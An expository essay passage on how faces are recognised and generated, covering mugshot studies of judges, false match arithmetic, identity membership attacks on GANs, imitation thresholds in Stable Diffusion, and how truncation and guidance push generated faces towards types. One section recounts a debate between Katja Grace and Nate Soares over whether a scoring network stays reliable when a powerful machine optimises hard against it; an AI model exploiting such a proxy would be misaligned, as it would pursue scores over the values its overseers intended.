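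These are correlations, and Ludwig and Mullainathan do not claim to have shown that either feature affects judges' decisions. They did run an experiment in which ordinary people decided whether to detain defendants based on criminal records and mug shots that the program had altered at random. Participants were more likely to detain defendants whose faces the program had made thinner or less groomed. Because the changes were random, differences between real defendants cannot explain the result, but it may not hold for judges.

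### What the experts knew

The researchers also asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide. None of them mentioned any aspect of the defendant's appearance except race. After looking at pairs of real mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face, but the staff named other features more often.

The practitioners' guesses were nevertheless about as accurate as the network's predictions on the same photographs. Each accounted for about 1.7% of the variation in judges' decisions, and together they accounted for 3.4%, so there was almost no overlap. The practitioners had apparently noticed something in the faces that the network's predictions did not capture. Although this result comes from only 360 guesses, it suggests that Ludwig and Mullainathan left the practitioners' intuition largely unexplained, even though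 they named some of what the network responded to. Investigating that intuition by the same method would require training a network on the practitioners' guesses instead of the judges' decisions.

### The part that remains unnamed

The main objection to the study is that the names explain so little of the network's prediction. The shares overlap, so they do not simply add up:

| Features | Share of the variation in the network's predictions |
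|---|---|
| Well-groomed | 2.5% |
| Heavy-faced | 3.8% |
| Both new features | 6.0% |
| Known characteristics and people's guesses | 22.3% |
| All of these together | 27.3% |

The features named so far leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained. A follower of Polanyi could reply that the participants named only the few features that are easy to describe, and that the rest cannot be put into words.

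Some of the gap may come from poor measurement. Two people's ratings of grooming in the same mug shot had a correlation of only 0.14. The researchers averaged about 11 ratings for each photograph in the test set, which removes much but not all of the noise. However, even if a perfect measure doubled grooming's share, grooming would account for only 5% of the network's predictions.

The unnamed part also includes the network's mistakes. Anyone who wants to know how the network works has to explain these too, including quirks that a study of judges could ignore because they have no connection with judges' decisions.

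Ludwig and Mullainathan reply that researchers can repeat the procedure as long as part of the prediction remains unexplained. They wanted to show that the method works and can find more than one feature, and they leave further rounds to future research, preferably with data from other places. The second feature accounted for more of the prediction than the first, so the method showed no clear sign of running out of features to find. However, a smaller share of participants agreed on the second feature's name.

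Each new round is also harder than the last, because the researchers have to match detained and released defendants on every feature found so far. They say nobody knows how many rounds are possible before this becomes impractical. They also accept that the method cannot produce a concept people do not already understand. Chen, a student who wrote about a seminar on the study, points out that phone apps can measure a person's pulse from a video of the face, although nobody can see it. If a prediction depended on something equally invisible, participants could study the pairs for hours and find nothing to name.

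The two new features raised the explained share from 22.3% to 27.3%, an average of 2.5 percentage points each. At that rate, it would take about 29 more rounds to account for the rest. This is a rough estimate, since later features might explain much more or much less, but it shows that the method could succeed and still produce a description that is hard to use. A lawyer could remember to check whether a client looked well-groomed, but she would have much more trouble weighing more than 30 named features at a glance.

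## The view that recognition can be checked without being explained

Some people think that how far to trust a face recognition judgement depends on how often judgements of that kind are wrong, and that anyone can measure this without learning how the judge reaches them. A hatchery can test its chick sexers in the same way, without knowing about the bead, by keeping the sorted birds for a month and then checking their combs to see how many were sorted correctly.

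Someone can hold this view whether they agree with Polanyi that the reasons will never be put into words or expect researchers to name thirty features eventually. But to check a judge, the tester has to know the right answers from some source other than the judge, as the hatchery does once the combs grow. The test cases also have to resemble the cases in which people will rely on the judge, and there have to be many of them. If a judge makes no mistakes on 10,000 pairs of different people, the true error rate could still be 3 in 10,000, because a judge with that rate would get through the test without a mistake about one time in twenty.

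### Two ways to be wrong about a pair

Face verification is the task of deciding whether two pictures show the same person. A system does this by comparing the pictures' similarity with a threshold, as in the toy sum for Holt. The *false match rate* is the share of different-person pairs that the system wrongly accepts, and the *false non-match rate* is the share of same-person pairs that it wrongly rejects.

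Suppose a tester has a million pairs of photographs of different people and 10,000 pairs of the same person. With the threshold at 0.5, the system accepts 100 of the million and rejects 300 of the 10,000, so the false match rate is 1 in 10,000 and the false non-match rate is 3%. Raising the threshold to 0.6 might cut the false matches to 10 but increase the wrong rejections to 900. The higher threshold suits a phone, whose owner would rather type a code now and then than let a stranger in. The lower one is better for an officer looking for a missing child, because missing the right face is worse than sifting through a few wrong ones. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the tester needs better photographs or a better network.

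### How often an invented face looks like somebody famous

A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 sounds low, but it applies to a single pair. Someone who asks whether an invented face looks like anybody famous is making a great many comparisons. Suppose the system compares the face with a gallery of 10,000 celebrities. The chance that it avoids a false match with any one of them is 0.9999. If the matches are independent, the chance of at least one is

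1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.63.

So about 63% of invented faces would match a celebrity even if the generator had copied nobody. About 26% would match two or more, so it is not very surprising that the two New York Times journalists named both Aniston and Gomez for the same face. With a gallery of 100, the chance of a match drops to 1%. To reach 1% with 10,000 celebrities, the system would need a false match rate of about 1 in a million.

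The matches are probably not independent, since some faces have many lookalikes and others have hardly any. If half of the invented faces matched nobody and the other half averaged two matches each, the overall average would still be one match per face, but the chance of at least one match would be 43%. That is lower than the 63% for independent matches, but still far too high for a match to prove much.

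How much a match proves also depends on how common copying is. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 generated faces are copies of somebody in the gallery, and that the system finds a match for 49 of them but also for about 600 of the other 950. Only 49 of the 649 matched faces are copies, or about 7.5%. That is not much higher than the 5% among all 1,000 faces, so a resemblance to someone famous is very weak evidence that the generator copied anyone.

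A match is stronger evidence if there was already a reason to suspect one particular person. Suppose an investigator learns that a company bought hundreds of photographs of Holt to train its generator, and compares a generated face with Holt alone. The probability of a chance match is then 1 in 10,000, so a match is strong evidence. A likeness that a viewer notices while browsing is much weaker evidence, because she has in effect searched every face she remembers, and nobody has measured her false match rate.

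### People from the training photographs

In the 2021 paper *This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces*, Ryan Webster and colleagues at the University of Caen Normandy found a way to tell copies from chance lookalikes. If a generator has learned a person's face from its training photographs, that person should appear repeatedly in its output, while a chance lookalike should appear only occasionally.

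They trained the generators themselves, so they knew whose photographs had been used. They also trained a separate recognition network on other photographs of 8,631 people, including everyone in the generator's training set. This network correctly identified the person in 86.1% of its own test photographs. They then generated 17,262 faces, twice the number of people, and had the network label each face with the name of the person it most resembled. If the names were spread evenly, each would come up twice. Under their stricter rule, they suspected that anyone whose name came up at least 20 times was in the generator's training set.

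The counts below are for Nvidia's StyleGAN generator and follow from the percentages that the researchers published.

| People in the generator's training photographs | People suspected | Of these, correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 69 | 17 |
| 58 | 74 | 30 |
| 111 | 59 | 41 |
| 220 | 49 | 37 |
| 440 | 28 | 12 |
| 880 | 21 | 3 |

With 220 people in the training photographs, three-quarters of the method's suspicions were correct, compared with about one in 40 for random guesses. With 880 people, the method did little better than guessing. An older, smaller generator revealed even more when its training set was small. The method found 49 of its 58 people, with 12 wrong suspicions, but only 3 people when the researchers trained the generator on 111. Webster and colleagues assume that this generator was too small to reproduce individuals when trained on many people.

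A person can still be detected in a large, varied training set if it contains unusually many pictures of them, as is likely for film stars. In a further experiment, the researchers combined 20 photographs each of 2,000 people with 300 each of another 80. The method flagged 32 people, 18 of whom were among those 80. Training for longer than necessary also made people easier to detect. After about 17,000 rounds, the generated pictures stopped improving by the usual measure of quality, but the method's accuracy kept rising.

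When the generator had learned from 30 people, the method also wrongly flagged 52 others. The network had given each of their names to at least 20 generated faces, partly because it had to choose one of 8,631 names and had no option for "nobody". But the false matches would not have been so concentrated on these names if everyone were equally likely to be chosen. Some people evidently receive far more false matches than others, so an average false match rate can badly understate the risk for them.

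These generators are now outdated, but the method has other uses. MIT Technology Review's *AI fake-face generators can be rewound to reveal the real faces* reports that developers could run the same comparison before releasing generated faces, and that people could use it to check whether someone had trained a generator on their pictures without permission. Jan Kautz, a vice president of research at Nvidia, pointed out that screening faces this way requires access to the training photographs. The researchers also warn that ruling out copying is much harder than detecting it, because the result depends heavily on how good the recognition network is.

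### How many photographs it takes

Newer generators accept text prompts that can name a person. This makes checking easier, because the tester knows whom to look for and doesn't have to search a gallery. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) used such prompts in *How Many Images Does It Take?* to estimate the *imitation threshold*, the number of training pictures of a person that a generator needs before it can produce recognisable pictures of them.

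The researchers took existing generators and compared people who appeared in the training pictures different numbers of times. Training one generator with 100 pictures of Holt, another with 200 and so on would have been more direct, but they estimated that it would cost about 10 million dollars. They used three versions of Stable Diffusion and one related model, because the models and their training pictures were public. They chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, ranging from people with no training pictures to Donald Trump, who had over 360,000.

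To count the pictures of each person, the researchers searched the captions for the person's name, but on average the person appeared in only 60% of the results. Captions that mention Mary Lee Pfeiffer, for example, often accompany pictures without her, perhaps because she is Tom Cruise's mother. The researchers therefore collected up to ten verified photographs of each person and used a recognition network to discard the pictures that did not match any of them. They set the threshold for a match at the similarity value that best separated pairs of pictures of the same person from pairs showing different people.

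They then had each generator make 1,000 pictures of every person, using five prompts such as "Close-up headshot of X". The *imitation score* is the average cosine similarity between these pictures and the ten training pictures most like them. People with few training pictures scored close to 0, and some of those with the most scored about 0.5. Finally, they sorted people by number of training pictures and ran a standard program that detects where the average of a series changes. They took the first jump in the scores as the imitation threshold.

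| Generator | Celebrities | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | 626 | 449 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 399 | 284 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 371 | 302 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 617 | 385 |

An earlier version of the study suggests that politicians need fewer pictures because they have more that show them alone, which may make their faces easier for a generator to learn. Among people with fewer than 1,000 pictures, politicians had about twice as many solo pictures (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024, *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*).

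The method assumes that a celebrity with 400 pictures shows what would have happened to another celebrity if the generator had seen 400 pictures of him. To test this, Verma and colleagues trained models on new people, using numbers of pictures above and below the estimated thresholds. The results agreed with the estimates to within about 10%.

An actor with 350 training pictures is not necessarily safe, because the threshold describes celebrities as a group, and the researchers estimate it at 399 plus or minus 85 for Stable Diffusion 1.1. Individuals can also be exceptions. Thandiwe Newton seemed to have only 172 pictures in the training set, but she scored 0.26, while celebrities with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. The researchers then searched for the other spelling of her name, Thandie, and found 12,177 more pictures. Cacee Cobb had 706 pictures but a low score, perhaps because she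 appeared alone in only six of them.

All four generators are now old, and the same method will not work on a generator whose training data are secret. Kramer and colleagues note that OpenAI has not disclosed the training data for its image generator, DALL·E. They report only an impression that it produced better likenesses of more famous people, as one would expect if it had been trained on more pictures of them.

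### When one unexplained judge checks another

All of these results depend on a recognition network, and nobody can explain how it recognises anyone either. A critic can object that if we distrust a viewer who sees Holt in a portrait but cannot say why, it seems odd to be reassured when an equally unexplained network also identifies Holt. And if the viewer and the network share a weakness, their agreement could mean that both have made the same mistake.

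Verma and colleagues ran into this danger in early experiments for their imitation study, when they measured faces with Google's FaceNet. It had trouble telling apart people from certain demographic groups, so the imitation scores differed drastically between groups. If a network can hardly distinguish the members of a group, a generated picture of one member will score as similar to all the others, and the generator may appear to have copied people who barely appear in its training data. The researchers switched to a different network and checked that it worked well across groups.

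But this example also supports the view that recognition can be checked without being explained. The researchers discovered that FaceNet was unreliable for some groups of people just by comparing its results across groups. They didn't need to find out which features it used. The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to think of the right comparison. For example, an error that affects everyone with a beard will go unnoticed until someone compares the results for faces with and without beards.

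A more general precaution is to use several judges that tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two networks each wrongly accept 1 in 1,000 pairs of lookalikes. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept the same wrong pair about once in a million. If the second network also accepts half of the pairs that the first wrongly accepts, this will happen once in 2,000, or 500 times as often. Networks trained on the same photographs by similar methods may well be closer to the second case. The five networks in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, however, disagreed about how far StyleGAN2 had leaked real identities, so at least some of them were wrong, although the disagreement doesn't show which.

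People are a more promising second opinion because they learn faces differently from networks. For the 2024 version of the imitation study, 15 participants rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities without being told the purpose of the research. Each compared 100 pictures with real photographs and rated the resemblance from 1 to 5. Half of the celebrities had fewer training pictures than the estimated threshold and half had more. The ratings put the celebrities in a similar order to the network's imitation scores (a rank correlation of 0.85). When Verma and colleagues counted a rating of 3 or more as a recognisable likeness, the ratings matched the threshold's predictions 82.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

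This answers much of the objection. The participants could not have described the features that convinced them any better than the network could, but people and the network are so different that their close agreement would be strange if there were no likeness. Both could still make the same mistakes, such as being fooled by an actor's famous haircut on another man. The panel was also small, and its ratings were averaged over many pictures, so they are weak evidence of whether people and the network would agree on a single difficult face.

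### What a panel is good at

Someone who relies on a panel should also check that its error rate was measured on the question she wants to ask. Experiments by Kramer and colleagues show how much this matters. They had ChatGPT make new pictures of 100 celebrities, most of them Hollywood actors, and asked people whether each picture was a photograph or computer-generated. ChatGPT refused to depict celebrities by name, so the researchers uploaded a photograph of each one without a name and asked for a new picture of the same person in a different pose. They then adjusted the pictures' brightness, contrast and blur by hand to match real photographs.

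The 115 participants were right 52% of the time, no better than guessing. They accepted 70% of the real photographs but recognised only 32% of the generated pictures as fakes. As one would expect, people who knew a celebrity's face well did better with real photographs. The researchers estimate that people accepted 59% of these when they found the celebrity extremely unfamiliar and 79% when they found the celebrity extremely familiar. But familiarity seemed to make people slightly worse at detecting generated pictures, reducing the share they detected from 34% to 29%.

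Familiarity normally makes people much better at recognising someone. The researchers suggest that it also makes them more tolerant of variation, because they have seen the person look so many different ways. If so, a fan may be excellent at judging whether a picture looks like Paul Rudd but poor at judging whether it is a real photograph of him. The experiment did not test how well fans judge likeness, since the celebrity's name appeared above every picture.

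In the next experiment, 127 other people saw each picture between two photographs of the same celebrity that were labelled as real. They now detected 56% of the generated pictures, and their overall accuracy rose to 58%, though they also became a little more suspicious of real pictures. Another 120 people saw three unlabelled pictures and had to say which one, if any, was generated. They were right 41% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but when one of the pictures was generated, they picked it out only 33% of the time. Comparison pictures are most useful when the viewer already knows they are genuine.

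The choice of panel members also matters. TechSpot reports an Australian study in which only a small minority of people, those exceptionally good at analysing faces, could reliably spot generated ones. Training may help the rest. According to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection* (2025), British researchers tested 664 people and found that five minutes of training improved their performance. Both studies tested whether people could tell generated faces from photographs, so neither shows that the same people would be the best judges of a likeness. Testing that would require pairs of photographs whose sitters are known.

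### Typical faces and the most facelike face

A low error rate on ordinary pictures may mean little when someone is trying to get a high score. Suppose a system wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 strangers to Holt. If someone generates a million faces at random, about 100 of them will match him by chance. If they keep only the face with the highest score, it is almost certain to match, so the 1 in 10,000 rate no longer applies to it. The lookalike calculation is a milder case of the same problem, because it also picks the best score from thousands.

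Faces also come up in a debate about a more extreme case, whether AI systems can learn human values. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that human values are fragile, so that a powerful machine might bring about a terrible future if it learned almost everything people care about but missed one important part. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, replied that one could just as well call faces fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical human face. Yet face generators, which learn from examples and not from a list of required parts, don't leave out the nose, and the faces they produce look human. She saw this as a reason to expect that networks could learn human values from examples too.

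Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was not impressed and said he wanted to see whether the "maximally facelike" image looked human. A generator makes typical faces, but he was worried about machines that search for whatever scores highest. Testing that with faces would mean searching all possible pictures for the one a network scores as most facelike, then checking whether people would call it a face.

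Several commenters thought this misunderstood how generators work. One pointed out that "maximally facelike" could mean the most probable face, which anyone can produce by setting the numbers in the latent list to zero. The commenter tried this with a version of StyleGAN2 and got a normal face. (The next section discusses why generated faces tend towards the typical.) The picture with the highest possible score might well look monstrous, but the commenter thought this hardly mattered because nobody makes faces that way.

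Soares's defenders answered that the most probable output is rarely the one we want. The most probable essay, one of them wrote, would consist of a single word. Someone who wants a very good essay needs a measure of quality that stays reliable even when a program searches hard for high scores, which is much harder to build than a model of ordinary essays. The same would apply to a machine that searches for plans that score highly on human values. A generator that makes convincing faces doesn't show that a scoring network would stay reliable under such a search.

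Grace's defenders replied that modern generators already combine the two. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step. One part of the system keeps the picture realistic while another pushes it towards the requested subject. If that push is too strong, the picture becomes less realistic, so users choose a moderate setting and get good results. The defenders argued that a planning system could work the same way and consider only plans that were both realistic and good.

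One critic accepted that this works for faces but thought faces were an easy case, because a good picture of a face is also fairly typical. The best plan for the future might be unlike any of the training examples, and staying close to them would then rule it out. The critic predicted that a diffusion model trained on pictures without faces would produce nightmarish faces if a classifier pushed it towards them. Nobody in the discussion reported running the experiment.

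Another comment narrowed Grace's claim to the point that a network can learn something as complicated as a face without leaving out an important part. Generated faces are good evidence for that, and she did not need to show that the networks that judge faces can withstand every attempt to fool them. Her point also answered a real worry, since people had doubted that networks could learn such things. But one reply was that the danger had always been that a powerful machine would not care about human values, not that it would fail to understand them. Another commenter said that people are very good, though not perfect, judges of faces but much worse judges of whether a plan would make the world better, so a bad plan could get past them more easily than a bad face.

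## The view that face generators learn types rather than persons

Generators draw typical faces more reliably than unusual ones. Some people conclude that viewers often recognise a type in a generated face, such as the leading man or the newsreader, and that the celebrity they name is only the best-known example of that type.

This view would explain why one invented woman reminded the two New York Times journalists of both Aniston and Gomez, since a face that represents a type can resemble many people, whereas a copy of one person should remind everybody of her. But chance would explain it just as well, so the view needs other support. Some comes from how generators work, and some from experiments on the faces they produce.

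### Moving a face towards the average

A training set contains few examples of rare kinds of face, so a generator tends to draw them badly. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), the paper that introduced Nvidia's StyleGAN, describes a remedy called the *truncation trick*, which gives up some variety in return for better pictures. StyleGAN first converts its random numbers into a second list of 512 numbers, *w*, and draws the face from that. The average of *w* over many random starts, written w̄, produces a sort of average face. Truncation moves every other face towards it:

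w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

The part in brackets is the difference between the face and the average, and ψ (psi) sets how much of that difference to keep. Suppose *w* has only two numbers, jaw width and the gap between the eyebrows. The average face is (4, 6), and a generated man with a wide jaw and close eyebrows is (8, 4), so he differs from the average by (4, −2).

| ψ | New face | Result |
|---|---|---|
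| 0 | (4, 6) | the average face |
| 0.5 | (6, 5) | half as unusual |
| 1 | (8, 4) | no change |
| 1.5 | (10, 3) | a caricature |
| −1 | (0, 8) | the "anti-face" |

At 0.5, different faces also become more alike. A second man at (6, 8) moves to (5, 7), and the two men end up half as far apart as before. A batch of truncated faces can therefore look related.

The StyleGAN paper uses truncation only with values of ψ below 1. Values above 1 make a face more unusual. Psychologists who study caricature use the same arithmetic to exaggerate a face, measuring how it differs from an average face and multiplying the differences. Negative values reverse every difference, which in the StyleGAN pictures often changed a person's age, hair length, glasses and gender.

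A label such as "newsreader" has its own average. *Art Creation with Multi-Conditional StyleGANs* (2022) reports that when truncation moves labelled pictures, such as flower paintings, towards the overall average, they gradually stop matching their labels. The paper's solution is to move each picture towards the average for its own label. By the same reasoning, a newsreader's face moved towards the average newsreader will still look like a newsreader's, but will lose whatever distinguished it from his colleagues' faces. *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023) describes truncation as making pictures "more typical".

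### How a prompt exaggerates

Most of today's generators are diffusion models, which make pictures out of noise. They don't use truncation, but their push towards the requested subject, called *guidance*, has a related effect. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to predict the noise in a picture both with and without a label, by randomly leaving out the label during training. When the network generates a picture, it makes both predictions at every step and combines them. With *g* for the strength of the guidance,

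guided = (1 + *g*) × prompted − *g* × unprompted.

The same formula can be written as

guided = unprompted + (1 + *g*) × (prompted − unprompted).

This is the truncation formula with the unprompted prediction in place of the average face and 1 + *g* in place of ψ. Because *g* is positive, the multiplier is always above 1, as in a caricature. If the unprompted prediction is (4, 6) and the prompted one is (8, 4), guidance of 0.5 gives (10, 3), the same caricature as before.

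In practice the multipliers are much larger. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual settings as 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4 for FLUX.2. The network predicts the noise in an unfinished picture and makes new predictions after every step, so a setting of 7 does not make a face seven times as unusual.

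Guidance also reduces variety. Ho and Salimans illustrate this with three round clouds of points, each representing a class. As they increase the guidance, each cloud moves away from the other two and most of its points gather in a smaller area. *Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) shows mathematically that the generated examples overshoot the average of their class and vary less than they should. *What does guidance do?* (2024) reports a test in which stronger guidance moved pictures of tigers further in the direction that separates tigers from other things.

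Guidance may exaggerate a feature that nobody wanted. In *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025), stronger guidance gave pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 unnaturally intense colours. Guidance also reduces variety, but according to *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), some diversity remains even at high settings.

These results suggest that generated newsreaders should look more alike than real ones, and more typical of newsreaders. But the results are about tigers and colours, so this prediction needs to be tested on faces.

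### What guidance does to groups

Kim and colleagues measured how guidance changes the share of women in generated pictures. In one experiment, they used a generator trained on the CelebA celebrity photographs and varied the strength of the guidance. The share of women varied by 39 percentage points when they asked for people with blond hair, and by 21 points when they asked for smiling people. Stronger guidance increased the share of whichever gender was already in the majority, although the requests did not mention gender. Blond hair and gender are correlated in the photographs, as the jaw and the eyebrows were in Clara's batch of portraits, so exaggerating one also exaggerated the other.

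Kim and colleagues then asked three text-to-image generators for photographs of people in 33 occupations, at five guidance settings each. With FLUX.2, the share of women in an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points between settings. For 25 of the occupations, they could compare the pictures with American workforce statistics. They used four wordings of the prompt for each occupation. Stronger guidance increased the share of men for 96% of the prompts about occupations where most workers are men, but it increased the share of women for only 40% of the prompts about occupations where most workers are women.

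The guidance formula offers an explanation, because it exaggerates the difference between prompted and unprompted pictures. Kim and colleagues infer that FLUX.2 generates more women than men when it has no prompt. Suppose that women make up 63% of the people in its unprompted pictures and 55% in its pictures of a particular occupation with little guidance. Women are still the majority in that occupation, but their share is lower than in the unprompted pictures, so stronger guidance widens the gap by adding men.

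Kim and colleagues tested this explanation by shifting the unprompted prediction towards men. The point at which guidance switched from adding men to adding women moved from 63% to 50%, and the imbalance between the two kinds of occupation shrank. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed the supposed cause and the effect changed with it. However, they relied on software to classify the gender of each generated person.

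None of these experiments involved a named person, so the effect of guidance on Holt's face is still an inference. If the generator was trained on thousands of photographs of him, the prompted prediction should contain his jaw and eyebrows, and guidance should exaggerate them into a caricature of one man, possibly exaggerating the haircut and lighting of his publicity photographs too. If it was trained on hardly any, it may associate his name with little more than being a man, perhaps of a certain age or nationality. Guidance would then exaggerate those few traits and produce a type. An experimenter could test this by generating images of famous and obscure people at several guidance settings and measuring the likeness at each one.

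### Faces that seem more human than photographs

The experiments on groups counted men and women, which does not show that an individual generated face looks typical. In the psychological theory of *face space*, each face is a point, placed according to how it differs from an average face at the centre. Most faces lie near the centre, so an average face has many close neighbours. People tend to find such a face familiar and attractive, but they confuse it with others and forget it easily. If generators mostly produce faces near the centre, people should respond to those faces in the same way.

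Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) began *AI Hyperrealism* by reanalysing data from Nightingale and Farid (2022), who asked 315 people to tell photographs of real faces from faces made by StyleGAN2. People judged 69.5% of the generated White faces to be real, but 52.2% of the real White faces. For faces of other races, the figures were 50.5% for generated faces and 51.3% for real ones. Miller and colleagues attribute the difference to StyleGAN2's training photographs, about 69% of which showed White people.

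They repeated the test with 124 White Americans, who each saw 50 generated and 50 real faces, all White. The participants judged 65.9% of the generated faces and 51.1% of the real faces to be real. People who made more mistakes about the generated faces were more confident about them.

To find out what had misled them, the researchers asked 610 other people to rate the same faces on 14 qualities, without mentioning that some were generated. As the theory predicts, the generated faces seemed more average, familiar and attractive than the real ones, and less memorable.

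The researchers also asked the 124 participants what they based their judgments on. Common answers included the eyes, skin, expression, symmetry, lighting and proportions. A cue helps only if it differs between generated and real faces and people interpret the difference correctly. Symmetry helped because the generated faces were more symmetrical and people correctly took symmetry as a sign that a face was generated. Attractiveness and lighting also helped.

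Proportions, by contrast, misled people, who took good proportions as a sign of a real person even though the generated faces had better ones. They made the same mistake with faces that seemed familiar or hard to remember. Together, these errors outweighed the cues that helped. People were also more likely to reject faces with smooth skin or lifeless eyes, but this had no reliable effect on their accuracy.

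Some of the participants' explanations resemble Clara's remark about the jaw. Participants often mentioned expression and picture quality. Both cues would have helped them, but neither measurably affected which faces the group judged to be real. The group also failed to use averageness, another useful cue. But these results are for the whole group, so a few people may have used the cues they named.

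When the researchers gave a computer program the average ratings for each face, it correctly sorted 188 of the 200 faces into generated and real. So people can see and rate the differences one by one, even though they combine them badly when they guess.

Miller and colleagues asked how familiar each face seemed but not whom it resembled, so a high rating could mean that a face was typical or that it looked like a particular actor. The ratings also cannot show why the generated faces were average. StyleGAN2 might have learned to favour common features from its training photographs, or truncation might have moved the faces towards the average after training.

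A later study, *Too good to be true* by Dunn, White and colleagues, also used recognition networks to measure averageness. It tested 36 super-recognisers and 89 motivated people with more ordinary skills. According to PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI generated faces*, participants saw 200 faces, and the real ones were all White. The super-recognisers did 7% better than the others. Recognition networks placed the generated faces closer to the centre of face space than the real ones, and the super-recognisers were more likely to identify a face as generated if it was close to the centre. *Too good to be true* reports no such pattern for the other group. In UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), Amy Dawel, who worked on both studies, says that the most advanced generated faces can be detected because they are "too right".

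Generators do not always move faces towards the average. In *Harnessing Quantitative Creativity to Explore the Uncanny Valley of Synthetic Faces*, Ramaswamy and Chockler gave FLUX a photograph of a student, asked it for a new version, and then fed each new picture back in, ten times in all. Over 16 such chains, the faces moved away from a set of ideal proportions. The typical deviation rose from 28 to about 36 on their scale, mostly in the first few rounds. This is only weak evidence against the type view. The study is small and preliminary, and its ideal proportions come from an artistic tradition, so moving away from them may not mean moving away from the average face.

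### The attractive face as a default

People tend to assume that attractive people are also happier, more sociable, more trustworthy and more intelligent, although there is little evidence that they are. In *When Algorithms Play Favorites*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2025) tested whether Stable Diffusion 2.1 associates attractiveness with the same qualities. They asked it for front-facing photographs of Asian, Black and White men and women, using either one of ten descriptions, such as "trustworthy" or "unattractive", or no description. They generated 200 images for each of the 66 combinations, for a total of 13,200 faces.

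A general-purpose image network turned each picture into an embedding, and the embeddings for each description were averaged. Among Asian and Black women, the average "trustworthy" or "intelligent" face was close to the average "attractive" one, and faces with unfavourable descriptions were close to the "unattractive" average. The pattern was weaker for men and inconsistent for White people. For White women, some favourable descriptions produced faces closer to the unattractive average than to the attractive one.

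In a follow-up, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, added 13,200 faces from the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 and measured each description by

average distance from "unattractive" faces − average distance from "attractive" faces.

If the "intelligent" faces are on average 1.2 from the unattractive ones and 1.0 from the attractive ones, the score is 0.2. A positive score means they are closer to the attractive ones. In both generators, favourable descriptions tended to have positive scores and unfavourable ones negative scores. The researchers found the same pattern, though weaker, with ArcFace, a network trained to recognise individuals, so a word for someone's character had changed features that the network uses to tell people apart.

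The two generators differed most when the prompt contained no description. Stable Diffusion 2.1 made faces closer to its unattractive ones. In version 3.5, the women were closer to the attractive faces, while the men were still closer to the unattractive ones on the general-purpose network's measure. The newer faces also looked younger. This may be one reason invented women remind people of actresses, who are often young and conventionally attractive, but the study did not measure resemblance to celebrities.

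No one judged how attractive the faces were, so "attractive" here means whatever the generator draws when the prompt contains that word. Software estimated the ages. The researchers noticed that Stable Diffusion 3.5 made its "unhappy" people look older and less well-groomed, as well as sad. The distances cannot show how much of the pattern comes from the shape of the face and how much from expression, age or make-up.

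Other studies have found that generators reduce whole groups to a few features. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) compared generated pictures with real statistics and found that Stable Diffusion exaggerated the stereotypes of some occupations until almost everyone pictured fit them. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, found that Stable Diffusion drew nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards, brown skin and traditional clothes. In a survey experiment, people who saw such one-sided pictures became more biased, even when the pictures were labelled as AI-generated.

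If a generator gives almost everyone in a group the same beard and clothes, a viewer can learn almost nothing from these features about which member it has drawn. She can still recognise the type without hesitation, and might easily say that a bearded man in a robe looks like a particular politician.

### A face that fits the pixels

In 2020, researchers released PULSE, a program that turns a tiny, blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. It searches a generator's latent space for a face that would match the blurred picture when shrunk to the same size. The blog AI Weirdness tried the program on pictures only 16 pixels wide. If the finished picture is 1024 pixels wide, each of the 256 original pixels gives only the average colour of 4,096 new ones. A great many faces satisfy that condition, and PULSE needs to find only one.

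Soon after the release, a Twitter user gave the program a blurred picture of Barack Obama, and it produced a white man who looked vaguely like Adam Sandler. Other people, including the program's developers, found that it tended to produce white faces even when the person in the original picture was not white. The generator had learned from the Flickr photographs that Nvidia collected for StyleGAN, and AI Weirdness suggests that too many of these may have shown white people.

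The blurred picture had lost most of what identified Obama, so the program had to fill in the details from the faces its generator had learned to make. Anyone who saw only the sharp result could have mistaken those details for evidence about the man in the original. The blog's author also tried a plush giraffe, which came out looking a bit like Benedict Cumberbatch, although he was not in the original picture.

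PULSE shows that a generator can replace a person's face with one of its usual faces when the input fits both. It does not show that the generator could not draw Obama, because the search may have stopped at a white face even though the latent space contained a better match. A fairer test would give the search a sharp photograph of him and measure how closely the generator could reproduce it.

### Telling a type from a person

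Generators clearly can reproduce individuals from their training photographs, so supporters of the type view cannot claim that they learn only types.

The mechanisms of face generators do not favour types over persons. A name is a label like "newsreader", only narrower. The average of a thousand photographs of Holt is still recognisably Holt, so moving a picture towards that average would remove an odd expression or unusual lighting but preserve his likeness. Whether a generator produces a type or a person therefore depends largely on whether it has learned from enough pictures of that person to distinguish him from similar people.

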